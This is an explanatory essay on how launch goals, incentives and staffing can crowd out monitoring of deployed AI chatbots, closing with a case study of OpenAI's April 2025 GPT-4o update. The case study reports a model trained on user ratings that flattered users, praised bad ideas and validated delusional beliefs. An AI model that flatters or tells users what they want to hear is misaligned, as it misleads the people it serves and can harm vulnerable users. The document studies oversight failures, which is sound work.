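*Goals Gone Wild* is the best-known critique of a large body of research showing that specific, difficult goals improve performance. Ordóñez and colleagues accept that such goals are powerful, but argue that managers prescribe them too freely and that researchers have neglected the harm, which includes narrow attention, excessive risk-taking, cheating and poorer learning.

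The Ford Pinto is the example from Ordóñez and colleagues that most resembles an AI launch. Ford wanted a car that weighed under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and was ready for sale in 1970. They report that managers met these targets by signing off on safety checks that nobody had performed, including one on a fuel tank that could ignite in a collision. Executives later discovered the hazard but kept the design because they calculated that lawsuits would cost less than a repair. Narrow attention may explain the missing checks, but it can't explain the decision to keep the design, because by then the executives knew about the hazard.

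Locke and Latham, two advocates of goal setting, challenged the critics' scholarship in *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?* (2009). The company stories are weak evidence because the critics picked firms where things had gone badly, and we don't know how many firms set equally strict goals without harm. The experiments are harder to dismiss. Besides the proofreading study, Ordóñez and colleagues cite one in which people choosing stocks had goals for both quantity and quality. When both goals were difficult, people sacrificed quality to meet the quantity goal.

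One remedy would be to include side effects in the goal, and the critics advise managers to make goals comprehensive. The stock study suggests that this may not be enough. A launch manager with two targets, releasing by 12 May and keeping misleading answers rare, could still compromise on the second because the date is much easier to check. And a goal can include only the side effects that somebody has thought of. NIST's workshop participants, who often found it unclear what to monitor, would have struggled to write such a goal.

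Still, the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. According to Ordóñez and colleagues, Locke and Latham had already listed ten pitfalls of goal setting, and they recommend learning goals instead of performance goals for complex tasks. For example, a monitoring team might aim to find the three most common ways a chatbot misleads customers, instead of closing 200 alerts a week. The critics reply that managers may find it hard to tell which tasks are complex enough to need a learning goal.

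In *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues restated their view that goals, like strong medicine, do both good and harm, and called for research on the full range of effects. The older experiments can't show how common the harm is, because most of them used simple tasks and measured only what the goal specified, such as the number of anagrams solved, so they couldn't detect side effects.

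Reaching a goal may also cause trouble. Ordóñez and colleagues argue that people relax once they have met a target, citing New York taxi drivers who went home early on rainy days because they had quickly earned their usual daily amount. If launch teams behave similarly, their attention would fall just after release, when real users first test the system. That is a guess, though, because taxi drivers who stop work have finished for the day, while a launch team normally has another launch coming.

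### Long watches

Attention can also fail when monitoring is someone's only task. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer move round a blank clock face in small, regular steps. Now and then the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the watchers had to report it. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour than during it, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

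Later researchers have proposed several causes. Some argue that continuous watching is hard work and uses up a limited capacity, while others think it is so dull that people's minds wander. Watchers who see few signals may also come to expect few, and so require stronger evidence before they report one. In signal detection theory, *d′* falls if people become worse at telling signals from noise and *c* rises if they become more reluctant to report signals, and both can happen in the same watch.

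The difference matters to anyone who manages a monitoring team. Suppose a reviewer at the electricity supplier reads 500 flagged conversations a week, of which five contain a real fault. If she starts with the same sensitivity and caution as the participants in the last of Nartker's experiments (*d′* = 2, *c* = 0.45), she will catch between three and four of the faults, on average, and raise about 36 false alarms. If her criterion then drifts up to 1 while her sensitivity stays the same, she will catch only half of the faults, but her false alarms will drop to about 11. Her manager sees the false alarms but not the missed faults, so he may well think her work has improved.

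The supplier could detect the change by planting a few known faults among the conversations and counting how many the reviewer finds. Planted faults would also make real ones seem less rare, which might help to keep her from needing more evidence before she reports one. Reading conversations is more varied than watching a clock hand, so her detection rate may fall more slowly than it did for Mackworth's watchers. But if she were moved to a launch for a month and then given a double backlog, she would have to read for longer at a stretch.

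### From minutes to months

Most of these experiments tested individuals for minutes or, at most, a few hours. They make it plausible that people working towards a launch will overlook side effects, but we can't use them to estimate how much monitoring a company loses, because a company differs in several ways from a person counting passes.

Unlike a single viewer, a company has many people who might notice a problem. If five people watched the basketball video independently and each had a 46% chance of missing the intruder, all five would miss her only about 2% of the time. Colleagues who share a task give much less protection. Hults and colleagues describe an online survey in which 95% of 699 anaesthetists and trainees assessing surgical cases failed to mention a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray. At that rate, five independent reviewers would all miss it about 78% of the time. The true miss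 rate was perhaps lower, because the survey asked only for comments on the case. Even so, a company gains more from a sixth reviewer with a different goal than from a sixth who is also working on the launch. Someone who notices a fault must also persuade a busy manager to act on it.

A company also gets more than one chance to notice a problem. The gorilla is visible for only a few seconds, whereas a chatbot that misquotes prices will keep doing so, and customers will complain. This is probably the strongest reason to expect companies to do better than the experiments suggest, but repeated chances don't guarantee success. Hults and colleagues mention a patient who carried a 15-centimetre piece of catheter for 12 years despite repeated X-rays and scans that could have revealed it.

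People who monitor AI systems full-time also expect to find faults, so they are more like baggage screeners than the basketball viewers. Goal shielding and inattentional blindness should matter more for engineers who divide their week between a launch and an older product, and for the executives above them. They may also be far more committed to their goal than a student counting passes for a candy bar, particularly if their pay and promotion depend on it.

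Evidence about whole organisations is scarce. Ordóñez and colleagues cite a study in which firms that frequently issued quarterly earnings reports were more likely to meet analysts' forecasts but invested less in research and development. This fits the idea that a near deadline draws effort away from work whose benefits come later, and the study covers quarters instead of minutes. But such firms may differ from others in many ways, and cutting a research budget is a deliberate choice, so the result is weak evidence about attention.

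A company could collect better evidence itself. It could plant the same number of harmless, known faults in its monitoring queue every week, then compare the share that staff found in the weeks before a launch with the share they found in quiet weeks. It would also need to record how many conversations they read. If staff read as many as usual but found fewer of the planted faults, the launch would be affecting their attention as well as their time.

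## How rewards and staffing starve monitoring

Staff who notice every side effect may still neglect monitoring during a launch, because launch work brings greater rewards or leaves too few people for anything else. The multitask model, from economics, describes the first case, in which a worker divides her effort between jobs that bring different rewards. The firefighting model, from management research, describes the second, in which a busy team skips preventive work and then loses even more time to urgent repairs. These models were developed with teachers, salespeople and product engineers in mind, so applying either one to AI takes some extra assumptions.

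### Effort follows rewards

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study workers with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. They begin with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and good writing. Both sides could be right, because rewarding one task affects both how much people work and which tasks they work on.

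A simple version of the model shows how this could happen to monitoring. Suppose an engineer at the electricity supplier puts effort *t*₁ into launching a new chatbot and effort *t*₂ into monitoring the old one. She gets a reward *b*₁ for each unit of launch effort and *b*₂ for each unit of monitoring. The rewards may include praise, promotion and her own satisfaction as well as pay. Her effort also costs her something in tiredness and lost free time:

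cost = ½(*t*₁² + *t*₂²) + γ·*t*₁·*t*₂

The squared terms mean that each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. γ, which is between −1 and 1, describes how the two tasks interact. If γ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, so working on one makes the other harder. If γ is negative, they are complements, so working on one makes the other easier.

The engineer keeps adding monitoring until one more unit would cost her as much as it brings in. That unit costs her *t*₂ + γ·*t*₁, and one more unit of launch work costs her *t*₁ + γ·*t*₂. Setting the first equal to *b*₂ and the second to *b*₁, then solving the pair of equations, gives

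*t*₂ = (*b*₂ − γ·*b*₁) / (1 − γ²)

The formula for *t*₁ is the same with the subscripts swapped. If the formula for *t*₂ gives zero or less, she does no monitoring. In the table, her reward for monitoring stays at 0.6 and only the reward for launch work changes.

| How the tasks interact | Reward for launch work (*b*₁) | Launch effort (*t*₁) | Monitoring effort (*t*₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (γ = 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
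| Substitutes (γ = 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Substitutes (γ = 0.5) | 1.2 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Independent (γ = 0) | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Independent (γ = 0) | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Complements (γ = −0.5) | 0.6 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Complements (γ = −0.5) | 1.0 | 1.73 | 1.47 |

When the tasks are substitutes, raising the launch reward from 0.6 to 1.0 cuts the employee's monitoring by two-thirds, even though nobody has reduced the reward for monitoring or told her to do less of it. Her total effort rises by a third, from 0.80 to 1.07, so her manager may well believe that the bonus has worked. At a launch reward of 1.2, she stops monitoring altogether.

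Launch bonuses reduce monitoring only if the two tasks are substitutes for the person doing them, as when they compete for the same evening. If the tasks are complements, the same bonus increases monitoring. For example, to test a new chatbot, an engineer might build a logging system that she can also use to read the old one's conversations. The more launch work she does, the easier each hour of monitoring becomes. An AI company probably has some substitutes and some complements, and which effect is larger may differ from team to team.

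In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the best reward depends on whether one task makes the other easier for the worker. Launch review and monitoring both help to keep a product safe, and each may be worth more to the company when staff do the other well, but that kind of complementarity has no effect in the formula.

### When nobody can measure monitoring

The supplier can increase monitoring by rewarding it more. In the example, if the launch reward is 1.0, raising the monitoring reward from 0.6 to 0.8 brings monitoring effort back to 0.4. But this works only if the supplier can measure monitoring, which is difficult. A month without reported faults is weak evidence that staff monitored well, and if the supplier pays for each alert closed, staff have a reason to close alerts without investigating them.

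A company that can't measure monitoring can still protect it by paying less for launch work. Let *B*₁ be the value to the company of an extra unit of launch work, and *B*₂ the value of an extra unit of monitoring. When managers can measure launch work perfectly, the best launch reward in this example is *B*₁ − γ·*B*₂. If both tasks are worth 1 and γ is 0.5, the best reward is 0.5, half of what it would be if the tasks were independent. If managers measure launch work imprecisely, the best reward is lower still, because the engineer bears the risk of an unlucky score. The calculation assumes that she has her own reason to monitor, such as conscience or curiosity. Without one, she would do no monitoring, however small the launch bonus was.

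Holmstrom and Milgrom take this reasoning to its limit with a builder who is renovating a house. A bonus for finishing on time would be easy to write into the contract, and such clauses are common in commercial construction, yet homeowners seldom use them. The explanation they propose is that commercial buyers can specify quality and check it, while a homeowner can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a builder chasing a deadline would neglect both. They prove that if the unmeasured part of the job is essential and the builder can switch effort freely between the two parts, the best contract pays a fixed sum with no bonus. (They mention a duller explanation too, which is that homeowners often change the design halfway through and would make the clause useless.)

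This proof assumes that people will do a fair amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as their employer asks. If so, a company that can't tell good monitoring from bad might do better to drop its launch bonus than to add one for monitoring.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that, in their model, an employer who can split tasks freely between two equally able workers should give one the tasks that are easy to measure and the other those that are hard to measure. The first worker should get strong incentives and a heavier workload, and the second weaker incentives. They call this a caricature of real job design, since tasks such as producing output and maintaining its quality often can't be separated. The same is true of parts of monitoring. For example, only the people building a new chatbot may be able to decide what it records about its own conversations.

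### Evidence for the multitask model

Most of the field evidence in Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper is about how firms arrange pay and employment. One pair of studies looked at makers of electronic components, many of which employed their own salespeople in some districts and used independent agents in others. The best predictor of using employees rather than agents was the difficulty of measuring an individual's sales. This fits the model if salespeople also build customer goodwill, which is even harder to measure, and would neglect it if paid strong commissions.

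Fast-food chains show a similar contrast between franchisees and salaried managers. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit incentive pay. Because a salaried manager, unlike a franchisee, doesn't lose money when a run-down restaurant declines in value, a large sales bonus might tempt the manager to neglect the restaurant.

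The model predicts both patterns, but they are indirect evidence for it. Firms may have other reasons for paying people in these ways, and neither pattern shows a worker cutting back on one task because the reward for another went up. The stock-picking experiment, in which people sacrificed quality to meet a difficult quantity goal, comes closer, although it studied goals and involved individuals working briefly on a simple task.

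Holmstrom and Milgrom say the model suits commissions and piece rates paid over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. At an AI company, though, the reward for a successful launch may be a promotion two years later or a reputation among colleagues. Engineers plausibly respond to these rewards as they would to a bonus, but how strongly is unknown.

### Firefighting and its tipping point

In the multitask model, monitoring recovers as soon as the launch reward returns to normal. But monitoring may not recover if skipping it has created new work in the meantime. Repenning (2001), in *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development*, studied this problem among engineers who design new products. Firefighting is the unplanned use of staff to fix problems discovered late in a product's development. Everyone in the field agrees it is wasteful, and Repenning wanted to know why it persists.

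He simulated a company that launches one product a year and takes two years to develop each, so it always has two in development. In a product's first year, engineers do preparatory work, such as finding out what customers want. In the second, they design and test it. The same engineers work on both products, and when time is short, they give priority to the one closer to launch. The launch date is fixed, so unfinished work shows up as faults in the product.

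Skipping preparatory work leads to more mistakes a year later. If *f* is the share of the preparatory work that engineers completed for a product, the chance of making an error in each of its design tasks is

*p* = *p*₀ + *p*₁(1 − *f*)

where *p*₀ is the error rate that no amount of preparation can remove and *p*₁ is the part that preparation prevents. More errors mean more rework on this year's product, which leaves less time to prepare next year's.

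In Repenning's simulation, engineers who complete 60% of the preparatory work in one year make few enough errors the next year to complete about 70%, and almost 95% the year after. If they complete only 40% in the first year, rework takes up so much of their time that they complete only about 25% the next year and less in later years. The tipping point is somewhere between 40% and 60%. A company that starts above it improves until it does all its preparation, while one that starts below it declines until it does none.

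A temporary overload can push the company past this point. In Repenning's simulation, the company recovered from a 20% increase in workload that lasted one year, but it never recovered from a 25% increase, even though its workload returned to normal the following year. These percentages depend on the values he chose for the simulation, so they aren't estimates for real companies.

A tipping point exists only if the company has enough staff to do all its work when preparation is complete but too few when engineers have skipped it. A company with more staff always recovers from a shock, and one with fewer slides into firefighting even without a shock. The closer the staff are to being fully occupied, the smaller the shock the company can survive.

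### A worked example with monitoring

Repenning describes engineers who skip work that comes before a launch, whereas monitoring comes after one. His reasoning still applies if monitoring prevents urgent repairs and staff prioritize those repairs over monitoring. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a team of about eight people at an AI company has 100 staff-weeks each quarter. Launches normally take 60 and monitoring needs 30, so 10 are spare. Each skipped week of monitoring causes 1.5 weeks of urgent repairs in the next quarter. The team does the repairs first, then the launches, then whatever monitoring it has time for.

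If the team left *U* weeks of monitoring undone last quarter, it has 100 − 60 − 1.5*U* weeks for monitoring this quarter and needs 30. It will therefore leave 1.5*U* − 10 weeks undone, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 30. At the tipping point, the team leaves the same amount undone each quarter, so *U* = 1.5*U* − 10, which gives 20 weeks.

The table compares what happens when launches take 85 weeks in the first quarter with what happens when they take 95. In both cases, the team starts with no monitoring backlog, and launches go back to 60 weeks from the second quarter.

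| Quarter | Repairs after an 85-week launch | Monitoring left undone | Repairs after a 95-week launch | Monitoring left undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 25 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 27.5 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 8.8 | 41.3 | 30 |
| 4 | 13.1 | 3.1 | 45 | 30 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 0 | 45 | 30 |

After the 85-week launch, the team resumes full monitoring by the fifth quarter. After the 95-week launch, it does no monitoring from the third quarter onwards, even though its launches have returned to normal. From the fourth quarter, repairs and launches together take 105 weeks, so the team must also work five weeks of overtime or delay launches.

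Temporary help can fix a lasting shortfall in monitoring, but only if it is large enough. If the company lends the team 10 extra staff-weeks in the sixth quarter, the team still leaves 25 weeks of monitoring undone, and by the eighth quarter it is back at 30. If the company lends 20, the team leaves 15 undone, which is below the tipping point, and it then recovers without further help. Cancelling 20 weeks of launch work would work equally well, but postponing it by a quarter would not, because the team would then face 80 weeks of launches on top of 22.5 weeks of repairs and would again have no time for monitoring. A manager who provides only half the help needed may wrongly conclude that extra staff make no difference.

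The team's ability to recover depends heavily on its spare time. If ordinary launches took 65 weeks instead of 60, only 5 weeks would be spare, and the tipping point would fall from 20 weeks of undone monitoring to 10. If launches took less than 55 weeks, the team would always recover, and if they took more than 70, it would decline even without a shock. A company that cuts spare staff to save money may notice no harm until a launch overruns.

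The result also depends heavily on each skipped week of monitoring causing 1.5 weeks of repairs. The tipping point is the number of spare weeks divided by the repair ratio minus one, or 10 ÷ (1.5 − 1) = 20 skipped weeks. If each skipped week caused less than about 1.33 weeks of repairs, the tipping point would be above 30, and the team could never reach it because it has only 30 weeks of monitoring to skip.

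The ratio is probably not so high for every kind of fault. In product development, testing usually exposes a design error before long. But a chatbot that steers poorer households towards more expensive payment plans may never produce a complaint, in which case only monitoring would create repair work. A supplier that skipped monitoring would then have fewer repairs to do. It would not be trapped, since it could resume monitoring at any time, but it would have little reason to while its customers bore the cost. The firefighting model is therefore more convincing for faults that eventually force the company to act, such as crashes, security holes and public scandals.

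### Why companies stay in the trap

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*, argue that managers let maintenance slip because they draw the wrong lesson from experience. When staff skip maintenance, training or documentation, output rises at once, and the harm appears months or years later. Managers see the gain but have trouble tracing the later loss to its cause. As performance falls, they demand more work, which leaves even less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this cycle the capability trap.

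They add that managers tend to blame their staff. Suppose a manager demands the equivalent of six more hours of work per person each week. Staff find two hours by cutting their breaks and four by skipping improvement work, without the manager noticing what they skipped. He concludes that they had been idle for six hours a week, three times the true amount, and pushes harder next time. Staff who hide their shortcuts to avoid punishment reinforce his mistaken belief.

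The trap can also change what a company rewards. Firms that depend on last-minute rescues promote the rescuers, who then favor people like themselves. One project leader told Repenning and Sterman that he had got his job this way. In the multitask model, this raises the reward for launch work and lowers the reward for monitoring, so a team that at first lacked only time may end up with less reason to monitor even when it has the time.

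*Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) provides the most detailed evidence. Repenning and Sterman studied two improvement programs in the electronic components division of an American carmaker and held 64 formal interviews with 56 people. The same executive led both programs. One, meant to shorten manufacturing time, cut the average from about fifteen days to less than one between 1988 and 1995. The other, meant to make engineers follow a more careful process when developing new products, achieved little.

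Engineers in the failed program mostly agreed that the new process was a good one, but said they had no time for it on top of their existing work. Some had to learn new design software while using it to meet a deadline, on computers that at first weren't powerful enough to run it. "The only thing they shoot you for around here is missing product launch," one engineer said. Senior managers blamed the failure on a lack of discipline. An AI company that tells an overloaded team to monitor more, without reducing its other work, might well see the effort fail and blame the team's discipline too.

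The successful program is evidence that companies can escape this pattern. Before it began, supervisors in the factories were under such pressure to meet daily targets that they wouldn't stop a machine to repair it. One likely reason they changed is that improving a single machine often shows results in less than a year, whereas improving product development can take several years. Some benefits of monitoring also appear quickly. A supplier that catches a wrong price will see fewer complaints within days, but it may wait years to learn whether it has prevented a serious failure.

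This is good evidence that people skip preventive work under deadline pressure, but much weaker evidence for a tipping point. Repenning and Sterman chose the two programs because one was a clear success and the other a clear failure, and both had finished before the interviews. They had little quantitative data on the failed one. To show a tipping point, they would have needed to see similar teams recover from small overloads but not from larger ones. They report seeing the same cycle in almost every organization they studied, in more than a dozen cases from industries including semiconductors, chemicals and oil, but they had a theory in mind and may have been quick to recognize it.

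Other researchers have extended the idea. *Tipping point failure and robustness in single development projects* models how rework can overwhelm an individual project as well as a series of them. *The Capability Trap* applies the theory to the American health care system and to the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis. Neglected maintenance can do terrible harm, as the bridge reminds us, but it is easy to attribute a disaster to neglect afterwards, and such cases can't show how often firms neglect maintenance and recover.

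### What reaches the executives

In both models, the company has a fixed set of tasks that everyone knows about. In practice, an executive can assign staff to monitoring only if somebody brings the problem to her. The management scholar William Ocasio built his theory around this in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997). He argued that what a firm does depends on which issues its decision-makers attend to, and that their attention depends on situations largely created by the firm's own rules, meetings and reporting lines.

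Ocasio's theory is about how a firm can fail to act on something that several of its employees have noticed, whereas the experiments on goals and attention were about what an individual fails to notice. Suppose the electricity supplier holds a launch meeting every morning, while the monitoring team sends a report once a month. By the end of the month, its executives will have discussed the launch about twenty times and the monitoring report at most once. Even if they are neither forgetful nor greedy, a fault that the monitoring team finds on the second day could wait four weeks for a decision unless somebody raises it in a launch meeting.

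The theory is harder to test than the two models because it gives no formula for how much attention an issue will receive. It is also easy to apply after the fact, since anything a firm neglected can be said to have lacked attention. Still, it suggests that where monitoring sits on a company's agenda may matter as much as how many people the company employs to do it.

### What an AI company's records could show

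To test the multitask model, a company would need to change the reward for launch work without changing the amount of work. It could introduce a launch bonus for half of its teams, chosen at random. If monitoring per person fell in those teams but stayed the same in the others, launch work and monitoring would be substitutes. The company could then check whether the fall was smaller in teams that used the same logging tools for both jobs. If monitoring didn't fall at all, the model would give no reason to worry about launch bonuses at that company.

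Applying the firefighting model requires several years of records of how many staff-weeks each team spent on launches, monitoring and urgent repairs. These records could be used to estimate how many weeks of repairs follow each skipped week of monitoring. Repair records alone would understate this number, because teams that monitor less find fewer faults to repair. An outside group could correct for this by examining a random sample of old conversations from busy and quiet quarters and counting the faults the team missed. The company could then see whether teams with more spare time had recovered from larger overruns.

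Meeting agendas and minutes are the useful records for testing Ocasio's theory. They would show how long it took for an executive to discuss a monitoring finding, and whether that delay grew as a launch approached even when the monitoring team was fully staffed.

Such records could also help explain why monitoring stays low after a launch. If launch rewards alone caused the fall, monitoring should recover once those rewards return to normal. It won't recover in a team caught in firefighting, whose records will show people busy with urgent repairs. Organisational drift can also keep monitoring low, but a team that has drifted would have time to read more conversations and would have got used to reading fewer. Extra staff would help only the firefighting team.

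## Launch review and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

AI companies seldom publish such records. OpenAI came closest in May 2025, when it explained how a faulty update to its chatbot ChatGPT had passed launch review. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and began withdrawing it the following Monday.

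OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the review stage by stage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give an outside account in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. The two accounts agree on most events but differ on how clearly OpenAI's testers had seen the problem.

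### The stages of the review

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI launched it in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year. Engineers often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one candidate model for review.

The review began with offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions that staff run without users. It ended with an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old one, and the company compares how the two groups respond. A blocking evaluation is a test that stops a release if the new version fails it.

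| Stage | What OpenAI examined | Power over the release | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Evidence for the decision | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model comes across to experienced staff who talk with it | Evidence for the decision | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
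| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether a malicious user could do direct harm | Blocking | Among the best of many candidates |
| Tests for hallucination and deception | Whether the model makes things up or misleads people | Mostly tracked | OpenAI gives no result |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Evidence for the decision | Favourable |

OpenAI also tests whether its most capable models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and has red-teamers attack the models. But it expected the April update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance.

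The tests that could block a launch were unlikely to catch sycophancy because they focused mostly on malicious users. A user whom a chatbot flatters hasn't asked for anything forbidden and may be the one harmed. Tests for deception were more relevant, but OpenAI had used them more to track progress than to block launches. The review had no specific test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discouraged it.

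Researchers at the company were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the review did not yet include their work. A method of testing for sycophancy already existed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

### How user approval became the goal

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

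Each change had looked beneficial by itself. An example with invented numbers shows how changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If user ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the flattering answer scores higher when

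0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* > 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*

which is true when *w* is above one-third. Now suppose that *w* starts at 0.20 and each of three changes raises it by 0.05. Any one of them brings it to 0.25, and the frank answer still wins. All three bring it to 0.35, and training begins to favour flattery. Engineers who tested the changes one at a time would have seen no warning.

OpenAI A/B tested the combined model, but the test used some of the same information as the training. A model trained to get thumbs-ups will tend to do well in a trial that counts them, so the favourable result was weak evidence that the model had improved. The multitask model predicts that approval, which was easy to measure, will be favoured over frankness, which was not.

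The A/B test also measured how often people came back. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users of the winning version, which staff called HH, were more likely to return each day. An OpenAI spokesperson told them that the company looks at this because it shows that ChatGPT is useful. But frequent use can also be a bad sign. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use does harm, because unhappy people may use it more, but it makes a rise in daily use hard to interpret.

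A larger A/B test wouldn't have solved the problem. Suppose an update pleases most people but draws one user in 10,000 into a delusion. A trial with 100,000 users of the new version would include about ten such people. If they liked what the chatbot told them and came back every day, they would appear in the results as satisfied users.

### The decision to launch

OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found HH "off" because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

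If OpenAI's version is right, the testers resembled the people in the attention experiments who half-noticed something odd. A specific question, such as "Does it praise bad ideas?", might have helped them. If the employees are right, staff had already identified the fault, and more observant testers would have helped only if the company had given their judgement more weight. OpenAI's statement that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" somewhat supports the employees' version. But after something goes wrong, people tend to remember their warnings as clearer than they were.

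OpenAI had to decide whether a few experts' subjective doubts were reason enough to hold back an update with good test results. It launched the update because users in the A/B test liked the model, and later called this the wrong decision. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, Willison (2025) wrote that the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results override the experts' vibe checks.

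That is easier to see afterwards. Whether a company should act on such doubts depends on how often its testers doubt updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI doesn't say. Suppose that testers find something slightly off in ten of every 20 updates, and that two of those ten have a serious fault. Blocking all ten would mean eight needless delays to prevent two failures. The company would lose less time if it treated each doubt as a reason to investigate, for instance by spending a day or two writing a test for flattery, and blocked only the updates that failed it.

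### Withdrawal within days

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early usage and feedback over the following two days. Almost immediately, users complained that ChatGPT was giving them unearned praise. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

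This was arguably a success for sustained oversight. OpenAI argues that tests will never catch everything and that real use helps it spot subtle problems. Staff took about two days to recognise a fault that the review had no test for, and about two more to remove it. A company that can reverse a release this quickly can reasonably take more risks at launch than one that can't.

However, this fault was unusually easy to find because it affected ordinary conversations, and users who thought it ridiculous complained loudly. The staff watching that weekend were also still concentrating on the launch. Their speed is some evidence that launch teams do not relax as soon as they have met their target, but it is little evidence of what the same people would notice four months later.

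The version that OpenAI restored, which staff called GG and which had been in use since late March, was sycophantic too. After the HH failure, Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. GG was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by restoring an earlier version. OpenAI described GG as having "more balanced responses", which may well be true compared with HH. But the weekend's monitoring had detected only the change from GG to HH, and GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

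There had been signs of trouble earlier, in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few deputies to look into it. OpenAI already had an investigations team, but it was looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

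The launch review didn't test for flattery, and the monitoring didn't look for users it might harm. More monitoring would have helped little if staff had spent the time looking for more fraud. The case is evidence that a company can overlook the same side effect before and after launch, even when its own researchers are studying the subject. It isn't evidence that launch work crowded out monitoring, because neither account says that OpenAI moved people from monitoring to the launch.

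### What OpenAI changed

In its May 2025 account, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the review, let volunteers try some models early, and list known limitations even for small updates.

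GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was less sycophantic and gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. But an addendum to the GPT-5 system card explains that OpenAI created new sets of test conversations about mental health and emotional reliance only with an update in October, and then ran them on the August version as well.

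OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the August version behaved as desired in 27% of the difficult mental health conversations and the October version in 92%. For emotional reliance, the share rose from 50% to 97%. On an existing test of conversations about self-harm intent, the August version scored 87%. This higher score is what one would expect if companies fix what they already test, although the tests may not be equally hard.

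The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult cases, defined the desired behaviour itself, and used a language model to grade the answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared more than 1,800 answers found 39–52% fewer undesirable ones than with GPT-4o, and agreed 71–77% of the time. Outside researchers also found GPT-5 safer. One of them, Nina Vasan of Stanford University, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it still couldn't detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. A later OpenAI post describes "safety summaries" meant to help the model recognise a risk that becomes clear only over time.

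OpenAI also began measuring distress among its users. In October 2025 it estimated that in a given week 0.07% of them showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. These estimates suggest that there were many such cases to find in the months when the investigations team wasn't looking. They don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's illness, since any population of that size includes many people in distress.

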